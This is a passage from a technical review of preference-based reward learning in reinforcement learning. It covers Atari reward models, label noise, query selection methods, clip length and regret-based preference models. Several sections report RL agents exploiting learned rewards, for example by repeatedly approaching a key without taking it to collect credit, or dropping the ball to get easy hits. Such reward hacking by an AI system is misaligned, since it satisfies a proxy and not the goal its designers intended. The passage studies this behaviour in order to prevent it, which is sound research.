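With a few thousand labels and no ensemble, overfitting was a serious risk. Ibarz and colleagues kept the adaptive weight penalty, the dropout, the batch normalisation and the assumed 10% rate of random answers from 2017. The coefficient of the weight penalty moved by 0.1% per learning step, so a thousand steps in one direction changed it by a factor of about 2.7. The team also used two other measures:

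- **Gaussian noise on the input.** The noise had an amplitude of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which makes it harder for the network to rely on exact pixel values.
- **An L2 penalty on the output.** An extra loss proportional to the square of each predicted reward pulled predictions towards zero. Comparisons leave the zero point of the reward open, so this settles it, and it also discourages extreme scores that the labels don't require.

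The team published no runs with any of these removed, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

The loss on the labels was a poor indicator of the reward's quality. Ties set a lower bound on the loss, because the loss on each tie is at least $\ln 2 = 0.693$ however good the model is. In Enduro, the loss was more than four times its lower bound, yet the learned rewards correlated closely with the game score and the agent played well. Points in Enduro accumulate with the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a point, and the synthetic annotator would prefer one of them. The reward model failed to learn many of these tiny distinctions but did learn that crashes are bad.

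### New agents on frozen reward models

For the frozen test, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best full-budget run on each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. If the reward model had accurately represented the game's goal, the new agent should have learned more easily than the original one, because it had the finished reward model from its first step.

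The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward models, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. At some point in training it found behaviour to which the reward model gave too much reward. The predicted reward then rose sharply while the game score plummeted.

In the 2017 Pong failure, all the labels came from early play. These frozen models had learned from labels spread across a whole successful run, so a lack of labels on competent play is unlikely to explain the collapse. More likely, the labels had corrected only the errors that the original agent ran into. A new agent takes a different path through the game and can run into errors that those labels did not correct.

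Ibarz and colleagues identify badly timed rewards, which an agent can exploit, as one source of such errors. The learned reward followed the score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000. For example, a reward model might spread the credit for picking up a key over the ten steps before the pickup. The total reward is correct in normal play, but an agent can collect most of the credit repeatedly by walking up to the key, backing away and walking up again, without ever taking it.

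A learned reward could agree well with the game score over long stretches and still fail when frozen. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* lists Hero among the games where the learned reward was well aligned with the score over 1,000 steps, and Breakout among those where it was poorly aligned. Yet performance collapsed under a frozen model in Hero and not in Breakout. The team had measured agreement on play from an already trained agent, which can't reveal errors in situations that only some other agent would reach.

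When labelling continued during training, exploits appeared but did not last. The score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen models and concluded that online feedback is effective at preventing it in Atari games.

The contrast within those three games is strong evidence for that conclusion, especially because each frozen model came from the best run. But the team froze only one model per game, and six of the nine games showed no collapse. McKinney and colleagues note that the test took up half a page and did not examine what makes such failures more or less likely. In their HalfCheetah experiments, they ran reward learning ten times per setting and trained five new agents on each resulting reward model. The Atari reward models were also single networks. Averaging five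 networks removed the failures in McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, but the 2018 study did not test whether it would do the same in Hero.

McKinney and colleagues also argue that if a reward model works only for the agent that trained with it, the method is really a way of learning a policy, with the reward function as an aid. This is a problem for someone who plans to reuse the reward function with a stronger algorithm, though not for someone who only wants a good Hero player.

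Continued updating helps only if the new feedback is correct. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) froze a reward model in tasks where the observed reward included an exploitable bonus. A model that kept learning would have learned the bonus too. Freezing was enough when the model already captured the true reward, but led to reward hacking when it did not.

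### Human labels and label noise

Contractors supplied human labels for some runs with demonstrations, at the full and half budgets. Ibarz and colleagues assumed a rate of 750 labels an hour, so the full budget takes about nine hours. Human labels gave better results than synthetic ones only in BeamRider. Results were similar in most games and clearly worse with human labels in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

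People might do worse because they make mistakes or because they want something other than a high score. To measure the effect of mistakes, the team had the synthetic annotator give wrong answers at various rates. Error rates between 5% and 10%, the range the contractors' own error rate fell in, had little effect in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and few comparisons are informative. Random errors are an easier test than real mistakes, though, because real mistakes probably cluster on pairs that are hard to judge.

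In Pong and Breakout, the bigger problem was what people chose to reward. They prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. Contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, perhaps to encourage exploration. This led to what the team calls "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating a useless behaviour. More labels from the same people would not necessarily fix these problems, because the labels reflect what those people were trying to teach.

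One reviewer of the paper by Ibarz and colleagues worried mainly about its heavy use of synthetic labels, and suspected that the program supplying them was just helping the agent reconstruct the game's own reward. If so, the reviewer wrote, the method should be compared with DQfD trained on the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues give those figures in an appendix. Training on the true reward scored 106,000 points on Hero, against 35,000 for the learned reward, and 12,400 on Seaquest, against 500, although the learned reward scored higher on Pong and Private Eye. They object that the comparison is unequal, because their labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

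### Demonstrations and the choice of queries

A selection rule can choose only from clips of what the agent has already done. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations made no progress, whatever the label budget. If the agent scores no points in any clip, the synthetic annotator labels every pair a tie, so no rule can find an informative query.

Demonstrations change the pool of clips from which pairs are drawn. Suppose that 1% of an untrained agent's clips contain any reward. About 2% of random pairs then include at least one such clip, or 10 of the first 500. If imitating an expert raises the share of rewarding clips to 10%, then 19% of random pairs include one, or 95 of the first 500. A perfect selector would find only slightly more, about 100, by searching 5,000 random pairs of the untrained agent's clips.

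Demonstrations could save a lot of human time. On Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and 1,133 labels outperformed agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. The demonstrations took about 84 minutes to record and the labels would take about an hour and a half, so about three hours of human work did better than nine. Ibarz and colleagues got further gains in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye by pairing each initial clip with a random clip from the demonstrations and automatically labelling the demonstration as better. With the full budget, this added 1,000 labels without extra human work. It hurt performance in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall.

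But wider coverage is only part of the explanation. The team had annotators compare pairs of demonstration clips to train the reward model on more of the game, and performance did not change. When they gradually removed the training term that favours the expert's actions, scores dropped in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Demonstrations were therefore also guiding the policy directly, which no choice of queries can do. No experiment in the study varied demonstrations and query selection together, so it remains a guess that demonstrations left less for an ensemble to add.

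Research on physical robots has treated demonstrations and preference queries as complements. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, observe that active queries alone are slow to find the rough region containing the true reward but very effective once they have found it. Their method uses demonstrations to narrow the possibilities, then selects queries to distinguish among those that remain. It can also include the demonstration in each query, so that the person always has at least one reasonable option. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, prove that collecting demonstrations before active queries is the most efficient order in their framework. Both methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which leaves far fewer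 possibilities to search than when a network learns a reward from Atari screens.

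## Choosing queries on simulated robots

Active selection most clearly outperforms random queries when the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. With neural reward models on simulated robots, it helped on some of the harder tasks but made little difference on the easier ones. One proposed explanation for this limited benefit is that uncertainty-based rules often select clips of behaviour that the current policy no longer produces.

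### Rewards with a few unknown weights

In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) used simulated tasks with three to six features each. In their driving task, the features were the car's distance from the nearest lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from another car. The reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is $w^\top \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features and $w$ holds the unknown weights.

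A query that compares trajectories A and B depends only on the difference in their features, $\psi = \phi(\xi_A) - \phi(\xi_B)$. Write $I = +1$ if the person picks A and $I = -1$ if they pick B. The method keeps a probability distribution over the weights and updates it after each answer with Bayes' rule:

$$p(w \mid I) \propto p(I \mid w)\, p(w).$$

Here $p(I \mid w)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of the answer, and $w^\top \psi$ is the gap in reward. The posterior has no convenient formula, so the method represents it with 1,000 weight vectors sampled from it.

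Random queries become wasteful as the learner narrows down the reward weights. Suppose there are two features and the person never errs. Their answers then depend only on the direction of the weight vector, which can be represented as a point on a circle. Each query corresponds to a line through the centre, and the answer shows which side of the line the point is on. If earlier answers have narrowed the point to a 10-degree arc, a well-chosen line cuts that arc in half. A line at a random angle crosses the arc one time in 18 on average, and the rest of the time the learner could have predicted the answer.

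Bıyık and Sadigh chose queries by volume removal, which looks for the query whose less informative answer would still eliminate as much of the distribution as possible:

$$\max_{\psi}\; \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_w[1 - p(+1 \mid w)],\; \mathbb{E}_w[1 - p(-1 \mid w)]\big\}.$$

If $\bar p$ is the average predicted probability of the answer A, the quantity inside is $\min(1-\bar p, \bar p)$. It peaks at $\bar p = 0.5$, so with this response model volume removal ranks queries exactly as the entropy of the mean prediction does. It also has the same weakness of giving two identical trajectories the top score. Biyik and colleagues later switched to information gain because earlier work had identified cases where volume removal fails and had found information gain consistently better.

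### Batches of ten

Synthesising the best query one at a time was slow. It took between 79 and 189 seconds per query on average, depending on the task, and the person had to wait. Biyik and colleagues mention that participants in the user study by Palan and colleagues raised concerns about the speed of such a system. Choosing ten queries at once reduced the average to between four and six seconds each, but it raised the problem of near-duplicates. The most successful of the 2018 batch methods, successive elimination, works like this:

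1. Sample 500,000 pairs of trajectories in advance and compute $\psi$ for each.
2. Score every pair by the entropy of its answer and keep the best 200.
3. Find the two remaining pairs with the most similar $\psi$ and discard the one with the lower score.
4. Repeat the previous step until ten pairs are left.

The alternatives were to take the ten highest-scoring pairs (greedy selection) or to group the 200 pairs into ten clusters and take the most central pair from each (medoid selection). Another variant clustered only the pairs on the outer boundary of the set.

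Bıyık and Sadigh measured success by the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights. Their cleanest test used an artificial system in which a query could have any combination of features and the simulated person sometimes erred. Over ten runs, one-at-a-time selection learned fastest, followed by successive elimination, boundary medoids, medoids, greedy selection and random queries. Greedy selection did significantly worse than the three methods that enforced diversity, so avoiding redundant queries helped measurably more than just picking uncertain ones.

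The ranking changed in two of the five robotics and control tasks. One-at-a-time selection did poorly on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land on a pad, and on Tosser, where a robot throws a ball into a basket. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that its optimiser got stuck on poor queries. It searched a continuous space of trajectories, while the batch methods chose from the 500,000 precomputed pairs. Because the methods differed in search procedure as well as batch size, these results don't show that asking ten questions at once is better than adapting after every answer.

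The paper's theoretical guarantee is much weaker than its experimental results. Greedy selection and successive elimination are guaranteed to remove at least $1-\epsilon$ of the volume that the best adaptive strategy would remove, given $b\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many queries, where $b$ is the batch size. With batches of ten, guaranteeing 95% of that volume requires 30 times as many queries. The proof reaches this figure by counting only the best query in each batch, as if the other nine provided no information.

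In a study with ten people, about 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for reasonable convergence on the ball-tossing task. One participant preferred collisions to leaving the road. The participants answered only queries chosen by successive elimination, so the comparison with random queries relies on simulated answers. The program that generated those answers used a weighted sum of exactly the features the learner knew about, which is the most favourable setting for active selection. In the 2024 successor, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik and colleagues build batches with determinantal point processes, a mathematical tool for sampling varied sets of items, and report that this performed best of the methods they tried.

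### PEBBLE and the effect of task difficulty

A neural reward model has thousands of weights instead of a handful, and a few separately trained networks are a crude substitute for a posterior. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) tested uncertainty-based queries in this setting. Its agent used soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from a large store of past experience, with two added techniques.

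The agent explored before anyone gave it feedback. For its first 10,000 steps, it received an artificial reward for reaching states unlike those already in its store:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert,$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th closest stored state to $s_t$. Doubling that distance adds 0.69 to the reward. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and a person has little basis for preferring one twitch to another. The exploration phase produces more varied and coherent movement, which gives the first queries something to distinguish.

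The system also relabelled every step in the store whenever the reward model changed. Suppose an early reward model gave a stumble a reward of 0.8 and a later one gives it −0.2. Without relabelling, the agent would keep learning from the 0.8 whenever it drew that step from the store. The 2018 Atari system avoided this problem by computing rewards on demand. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of relabelling.

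The ablations used Quadruped-walk, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, with 1,400 synthetic labels collected in 20 sessions and ten runs per curve. Relabelling significantly improved performance. Adding the exploration phase then increased both learning speed and final performance. Exploration also helped on two of three tasks when added to a reimplementation of the 2017 method, so its benefit doesn't depend on SAC.

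The team compared uniform sampling, ensemble disagreement (with three networks) and entropy as rules for choosing queries. Both uncertainty-based rules beat uniform sampling on Quadruped-walk, but neither improved on it for Walker, a two-legged robot, or Cheetah, a running one. On the robot-arm tasks, the three rules differed little for closing a drawer and opening a window, while the uncertainty-based rules generally did better on the harder tasks.

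Lee and colleagues attribute this pattern to task complexity, though a ceiling effect may also contribute. With 1,400 labels, the full PEBBLE system matched SAC trained on the true reward on all three locomotion tasks. If uniform queries also come close to that level on the easy tasks, other selection rules have little room to do better. A test with fewer labels might have shown differences between the rules on Walker and Cheetah.

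Entropy succeeded even though it can't distinguish missing knowledge from noisy answers. The experiment removed most of the noise that disagreement is supposed to avoid, because the program that supplied the labels never made a mistake. Only pairs with nearly equal true rewards had inherently uncertain answers.

PEBBLE also needed few labels from people. One of the researchers taught a simulated Hopper to backflip with 50 queries, while the 2017 method needed about 900. The two methods differed in their exploration, relabelling, algorithm and selection rule, so the reduction is only weak evidence of how much choosing queries helps.

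### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

A program that always gives the right answer is an unrealistic stand-in for a person. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with six simulated teachers, five of which differ from the perfect one in a single respect:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true total |
| Stoc | Picks each clip with its Bradley-Terry probability, with rationality coefficient $\beta = 1$ |
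| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Discards the pair if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

The myopic teacher judges long clips mostly by their final steps. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and the first step carries 0.6% of the weight of the last. The thresholds for skipping and ties rise as the agent improves. If the agent earns 400 points in a 1,000-step episode, an average 50-step clip is worth 20 points, and the Equal teacher calls a tie when two clips differ by less than 2 points, a tenth of that average.

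Stoc and Mistake both give wrong answers, but they should affect query selection differently. Mistake is wrong equally often on every pair, while Stoc is wrong 27% of the time when the clips differ by one point and 0.7% of the time when they differ by five. Selecting close pairs would therefore produce more wrong labels from Stoc than selecting pairs at random.

The benchmark has two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Overall performance varied widely with the teacher. PEBBLE and the reimplemented 2017 method did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly with the Stoc and Mistake teachers. On Quadruped, ties and skipped queries were more useful than forced choices from the Oracle. PEBBLE beat the 2017 method on most tasks.

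Lee and colleagues compared query rules only on Quadruped, the task where choosing queries by uncertainty had already helped PEBBLE. They tested uniform sampling, disagreement, entropy and a coverage rule that spreads the queries as widely as possible over the candidate clips. They also tested two hybrids that first kept the most uncertain pairs and then chose a widely spread subset of them. Disagreement and entropy on their own performed best. Coverage was no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute.

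This differs from the result with linear rewards, where diversity clearly helped. One possible reason is the way B-Pref measured distance. It joined all the states in a pair's two clips into one list and compared the lists, so two clips of the same stride that started half a step apart could look very different. Bıyık and Sadigh measured distance between a few features that determined the reward, so pairs that were far apart differed in ways that mattered to the reward.

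The uncertainty-based rules also produced more ties. With 2,000 queries to the Equal teacher on Quadruped, they received fewer clear preferences than the other rules but led to better agents. A tie is informative if half the ensemble predicted that one clip would win and half predicted the other, because it counts against both predictions. The comparison doesn't account for the extra effort of judging ties, which a program recognises instantly but a person might identify only after watching two nearly equal clips several times.

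B-Pref tested two other choices from the 2017 design. Asking more questions early brought no large gain over a constant rate in most of the environments. Assuming that 10% of answers were random made only a marginal difference on Walker, even with a teacher that was wrong 10% of the time. B-Pref softened the labels (a certain preference became 0.95 instead of 1), whereas the 2017 system softened the predictions, so the second test isn't an exact test of the original component.

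### Choosing from recorded behaviour

Shin, Dragan and Brown studied recorded behaviour, which avoids the complication of a pool of candidate clips that changes while the reward model learns. Before testing any queries, they checked whether the reward mattered in the standard benchmark tasks and found that it often didn't. On recordings of a mediocre Hopper policy, an agent trained on the true reward scored 1,152, while one trained on a constant reward scored 1,193. Algorithms that learn from recordings stay close to the recorded actions, so with good recordings they can succeed by imitation alone.

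The team therefore concentrated on five tasks where an uninformative reward clearly hurt performance. They estimated uncertainty either with an ensemble of seven networks or with a single network that scored each clip 30 times with dropout left on, which gives a spread of scores. They combined each estimate with either a disagreement rule or an information-gain rule to choose queries. The results below are averages over three runs, scaled so that an agent trained on the true reward gets 100 and a random policy gets 0.

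| Task | Random | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Traffic merging | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

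Ensembles beat dropout on all five tasks, whether queries were chosen by disagreement or by information gain. Dropout was usually worse than random queries. With ensembles, disagreement did better than information gain on three tasks and worse on two. The paper concludes that ensemble disagreement beat random queries on all five tasks, but in its own results random queries were 21 points ahead on traffic merging.

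Three runs are too few to support fine distinctions. Shin and colleagues also summarised their results with the interquartile mean, which gives less weight to extreme runs. On that measure, ensemble disagreement's 15-point advantage in the medium maze shrinks to less than one point (91.4 against 90.6). In the kitchen task, the order of the two ensemble rules reverses, to 138.5 for disagreement and 102.8 for information gain.

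The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm mattered at least as much. The scores in the table come from advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to higher reward. When the team switched to conservative Q-learning, choosing queries by ensemble disagreement scored lower than choosing them at random in both mazes (54.8 against 87.0 in the small one and 33.1 against 41.1 in the medium one). Information gain with the same kind of ensemble scored 100.4 and 115.4. Shin and colleagues suspect that query selection and policy learning interact in complex ways. How a selection rule ranks under one algorithm is therefore weak evidence of how it ranks under another.

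They also varied the size of the ensemble on the mediocre Hopper recordings. Disagreement scored 1,025 with three networks, 1,116 with seven and 1,100 with fourteen. A constant reward had scored 1,193 on the same task, so the task is a poor test of whether one reward model is better than another. These scores are therefore only weak evidence that the three networks used in 2017 and in PEBBLE were too few.

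Six people each labelled 100 random pairs for the medium maze. The researchers gave each method 15 of a person's 100 answers, chosen at random or by one of the active rules. Random queries scored an average of 119.75 across the six people and ensemble disagreement 117.25, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Random queries did better for four people and disagreement for two, though for one of those two the margin was only 0.01 points. When the researchers pooled all 600 answers and again used 15, random queries scored 122.5 and disagreement 122.6.

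Shin and colleagues attribute the individual results to the small pool, since 100 candidates may include few exceptionally informative pairs. That is plausible, but choosing 15 from 100 is not much less selective than the one-in-ten choice in 2017, and choosing 15 from 600 is more selective. Yet the larger pool did not measurably improve the results of choosing queries by disagreement. With so few people and such small differences, the test can't establish that random queries are better, but it doesn't support using disagreement to choose queries for real people to label.

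### Queries about behaviour the policy has left behind

In the traffic-merging task, after ten rounds, the reward models trained with active methods predicted preferences between unseen pairs of recorded clips with 86% to 89% accuracy, compared with 84% for random queries. Yet every active method produced a worse policy than random queries did, so a reward model can become more accurate over the whole pool of clips without becoming more useful to the agent.

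Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose an explanation for why choosing queries by disagreement may not help agents that train while people answer queries. Systems such as PEBBLE draw candidate clips from a store that includes behaviour from much earlier in training. A disagreement rule may pick a strange old movement because the reward model has never learned to score it. The answer improves the reward model on behaviour that the current policy no longer produces, so it does little to improve the policy.

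They illustrated this with a point that moves towards a goal in a 10-by-10 square, by up to one unit in each direction per step. They ran PEBBLE with uniform queries, disagreement queries and queries restricted to recent behaviour, and plotted the selected clips against the places the current policy visited. Uniform and disagreement queries typically fell outside that area, while recent queries stayed inside it. The agent learned significantly faster with recent queries. The reward it learned differed from the true reward but penalised detours more strictly.

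Their full method, QPA, made three changes to PEBBLE:

- It drew query clips at random from the ten most recent trajectories, using a single reward network and no measure of uncertainty.
- It took half of the experience for each policy update from those same trajectories.
- It cut each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs with the same label, to give the reward model more training data.

On six locomotion tasks, with five runs each and equal numbers of labels, QPA clearly outperformed PEBBLE with disagreement queries. It also outperformed SURF, a later method that adds the reward model's confident predictions to the training data. On three robot-arm tasks, QPA also used its labels more efficiently, though the results varied more between runs.

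That comparison can't show how much of the gain came from query choice, because the policy updates and training data also changed. Hu and colleagues added the changes to PEBBLE step by step and found that recent queries helped, but the method succeeded only when they were combined with the change to policy updates. The shorter pairs usually helped too. In a more direct test, they kept the rest of QPA fixed and drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the entire store. Performance declined on the locomotion tasks, which supports the claim that labeling old clips is wasteful.

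Misalignment can't explain every disappointing result from choosing queries by disagreement. Hu and colleagues cite the 2018 Atari study as part of the puzzle they set out to solve, but its annotator compared clips from the latest round of play. The 2017 system also took its candidates from the agent's latest behaviour. Both algorithms in the 2017 study were on-policy, meaning they learned only from current behaviour, and Hu and colleagues say the problem doesn't arise for such methods. The 2017 study's mixed results must have some other cause, such as noisy estimates from three networks or attention to rare movements within the latest clips.

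QPA also leaves open whether choosing queries by disagreement would help once the pool contains only recent clips. It chose queries at random from that pool, and its main comparisons were with methods that chose by disagreement from a pool that also included older behaviour. Testing both random and disagreement-based selection on each pool would separate the effect of the pool from the effect of the selection rule.

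Restricting labels to current behaviour may also have a drawback. On two quadruped tasks, QPA at first learned faster than an agent trained on the true reward, then stopped improving once the labels ran out. A reward model trained mostly on recent clips may have had little basis for judging better behaviour. McKinney and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their HalfCheetah experiments. Hu and colleagues tested only the agent that trained alongside the reward model, and that test is likely to favour labels restricted to current behaviour.

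## How long the compared clips should be

Clip length may matter more than the rule for picking clips. *LEMUR* examined both on one simulated robot and found that length had the larger effect.

The method trains agents to balance the wishes of several people, with a separate reward model for each. Its ablations used MO-Cheetah, a version of the running robot HalfCheetah with two scripted teachers. One teacher put 60% of the weight on speed and 40% on saving effort, and the other reversed those weights. The researchers compared segments of 50 steps, 35 steps and a single step, with five runs for each length. Agents trained on the shorter segments learned faster at first but levelled off after about 200,000 of 750,000 training steps. Agents trained on 50-step segments overtook them and kept improving.

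In a separate test, the team kept clip length fixed and, instead of sampling pairs uniformly, selected the most uncertain ones, measured by entropy, from a pool ten times as large as needed. Agents trained on these pairs performed better throughout, but the gain was small compared with the effect of length. *LEMUR* concludes that the amount of behaviour each query covers matters significantly more than which segments are chosen.

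That conclusion rests on one environment and on programs that never made a mistake. The two tests are also hard to compare, because the researchers shortened the clips by a factor of up to 50, to a length that few systems would use. Cheetah may be a poor environment for detecting a benefit from query selection, since Lee and colleagues had found none on their Cheetah task with PEBBLE. *LEMUR* drew every query from behaviour recorded before training on the learned rewards began, so neither sampling rule could select anything the agents did as they improved.

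The ablation's stated budget is 300 queries per teacher, although the paper's settings list 300 per session and a default total of 3,900. With 300 queries, pairs of 50-step clips cover 30,000 steps of behaviour and pairs of single steps cover 600. Coverage alone doesn't easily explain why the results for 35-step clips also levelled off early, since those clips cover 70% as much behaviour as 50-step clips.

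Lee and colleagues varied clip length in PEBBLE in 2021. On Quadruped-walk, over ten runs, longer clips gave better results than single steps, as they had on the robot tasks in 2017. The team normally used 50-step clips for walking and running and 10-step clips for robot arms.

Both papers suggest that longer segments give the reward model more context. Context also makes a clip easier for a person to judge, but a program that adds up the true rewards doesn't need it. The gain in these tests must therefore come from what the reward model learns from each answer. None of the tests held total viewing time constant, so they show that long clips are better per label, but not that they make better use of a person's time.

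### Information per label and per step

An idealised example separates the two. Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $w$, and let $\psi$ be the difference in features between two clips of $k$ steps. Assume that each step contributes an independent, normally distributed amount to $\psi$, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. If people answer with the Bradley-Terry probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w^\top\psi})$, the average Fisher information in one label is

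$$\mathcal{I}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(1-p)\,\psi\psi^\top\big].$$

Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of an answer responds to a small change in the weights. Longer clips increase it through $\psi\psi^\top$, because their features differ by more, but they also make it more obvious which clip is better, which reduces the information by pushing $p(1-p)$ towards zero.

The balance depends on which aspect of the weights one wants to learn. Errors in the relative importance of the features, such as speed against effort, lie in directions at right angles to $w$. The information in each such direction is $k\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$. For short clips, $p(1-p)$ stays close to 1/4, so the information is about $k\sigma^2/4$ and doubles when the length doubles. For long clips, the typical gap in reward grows like $\sqrt{k}$, so the share of pairs close enough to be informative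 shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$. The information then approaches $\sigma\sqrt{k}/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lVert w\rVert)$, and doubling the length adds only about 41%.

The table gives values for $\lVert w\rVert = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Steps per clip | Relative weights, per label | Relative weights, per label and step | Overall scale, per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.053 |
| 4 | 0.207 | 0.052 | 0.144 |
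| 16 | 0.606 | 0.038 | 0.242 |
| 64 | 1.459 | 0.023 | 0.231 |
| 256 | 3.114 | 0.012 | 0.148 |

A label comparing two 64-step clips gives about 25 times as much information about the reward's relative weights as a label comparing two single steps, but less than half as much per step watched. Information about the reward's overall scale peaks somewhere between 16 and 64 steps and then falls. The scale is inferred from how often people pick the worse clip at a given difference in reward, and with very long clips they almost never pick it. Losing this information is usually harmless, because doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

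Consecutive moments of real behaviour are far from independent, which favours longer clips. In the extreme case, every step repeats the same difference between the clips, so the total gap grows in proportion to the clip length $k$. The information per step rises with length at first, because a longer look at the same difference makes the answer more reliable, and later stays constant.

The example also assumes that people make mistakes, so that their error rate reveals the size of a gap. With a teacher that never errs, single-step comparisons can rank steps but can't measure the gaps between them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses this to prove that such comparisons may not determine the best policy. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one step with a reward of −10, or in two steps with a reward of −4 each. The longer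 route is better, because its total is −8. If its steps had a reward of −6 each, its total would be −12 and it would be worse. In both cases an error-free teacher prefers each step of the longer route to the −10 step, so single-step comparisons can't distinguish the two cases, but a comparison of two-step clips can. Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar problem for any fixed clip length by adding steps to the longer route.

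This may partly explain why single steps did badly with scripted teachers. A reward model that ranks steps correctly can guide an agent early on, even if it gets the trade-offs between them wrong.

### Viewing time

*SP3O* (2026), a method that learns from comparisons of segments without a reward model, analyses clip length when the total number of viewed steps is fixed. A budget of $N$ steps allows $N/(2L)$ comparisons of clips with $L$ steps each. For example, 1,000 steps allow 500 comparisons of single steps or ten comparisons of 50-step clips.

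In the example with independent steps, single steps would always be best by that measure. *SP3O* favours an intermediate length because it assumes that people also judge the situation at the end of a clip, and do so inaccurately. With single steps, collecting more comparisons does not reduce this error. In longer clips the error matters less, because the analysis discounts it with distance from the start, but there are fewer comparisons to average over, so the best length balances the two sources of error.

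People also need some time to answer however short the clip is, which is why the 2017 team avoided very short clips. If an answer takes 3 seconds plus the clip's running time, and the information it gives grows as the square root of the clip's length, then 3-second clips give the most information per second of the person's time.

Neither PEBBLE nor *LEMUR* tested different clip lengths on people. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues showed their human teachers one-second clips. For *LEMUR*, members of the research team each compared 200 pairs of 50-step clips in under 30 minutes, an average of less than nine seconds per pair. They knew the task and the method, so an outsider might take longer.

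### Credit and ties

A longer clip makes it harder to work out which moments led to the preference. Knox and colleagues expect a trade-off, because longer clips also contain more varied combinations of events.

*PAWS* (2026) provides some evidence that scores for whole segments are more reliable than scores for their parts. The method learns an advantage function, which scores actions relative to the alternatives, and then uses it to update the policy on whole segments. In one test, the team trained this function once, on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, and then updated policies on segments of 64, 32, 16 or 8 steps. Policies updated on shorter segments performed worse, even though all of them relied on the same comparisons.

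The team also checked how well the resulting policies preserved an expert policy's ranking of behaviour. The average rank correlation was 0.22 with segment-based updates and 0.05 with single-step updates. Both figures are low, so the segment-based updates did not recover the expert's judgement of individual moments, even though they made better use of segment scores.

When rewards are rare, short clips often contain nothing to judge. If an agent scores a point in 1% of steps, independently of what came before, neither clip contains a point in 98% of single-step pairs. With 50-step clips, that share falls to 37%. A scripted teacher labels all of these pairs as ties, which teach a reward model little about how to score points. MO-Cheetah rewards speed and penalises effort at every step, so even single steps rarely tie there. Very short clips could do much more harm in a game where most moments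 bring no points than they do in MO-Cheetah.

### Judging more than the reward inside the clip

The Bradley-Terry formula, as these systems use it, assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, meaning the total reward inside it. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Where actions have predictable results,

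$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that an agent could still collect from state $s$ onwards. The clip with lower regret is more likely to win, with the same logistic formula as before.

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and every step costs 1. One clip shows it driving two steps closer, and the other shows it driving two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of $-5-(-2-3)=0$, and the second has a regret of $-5-(-2-7)=4$. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip with probability 0.98, which seems much closer to what most viewers would do.

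To test the idea on people, the team recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants learned the rules of a grid world in which a van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. They then compared pairs of segments, each normally three steps long. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the team had 1,812 judgements from 50 people.

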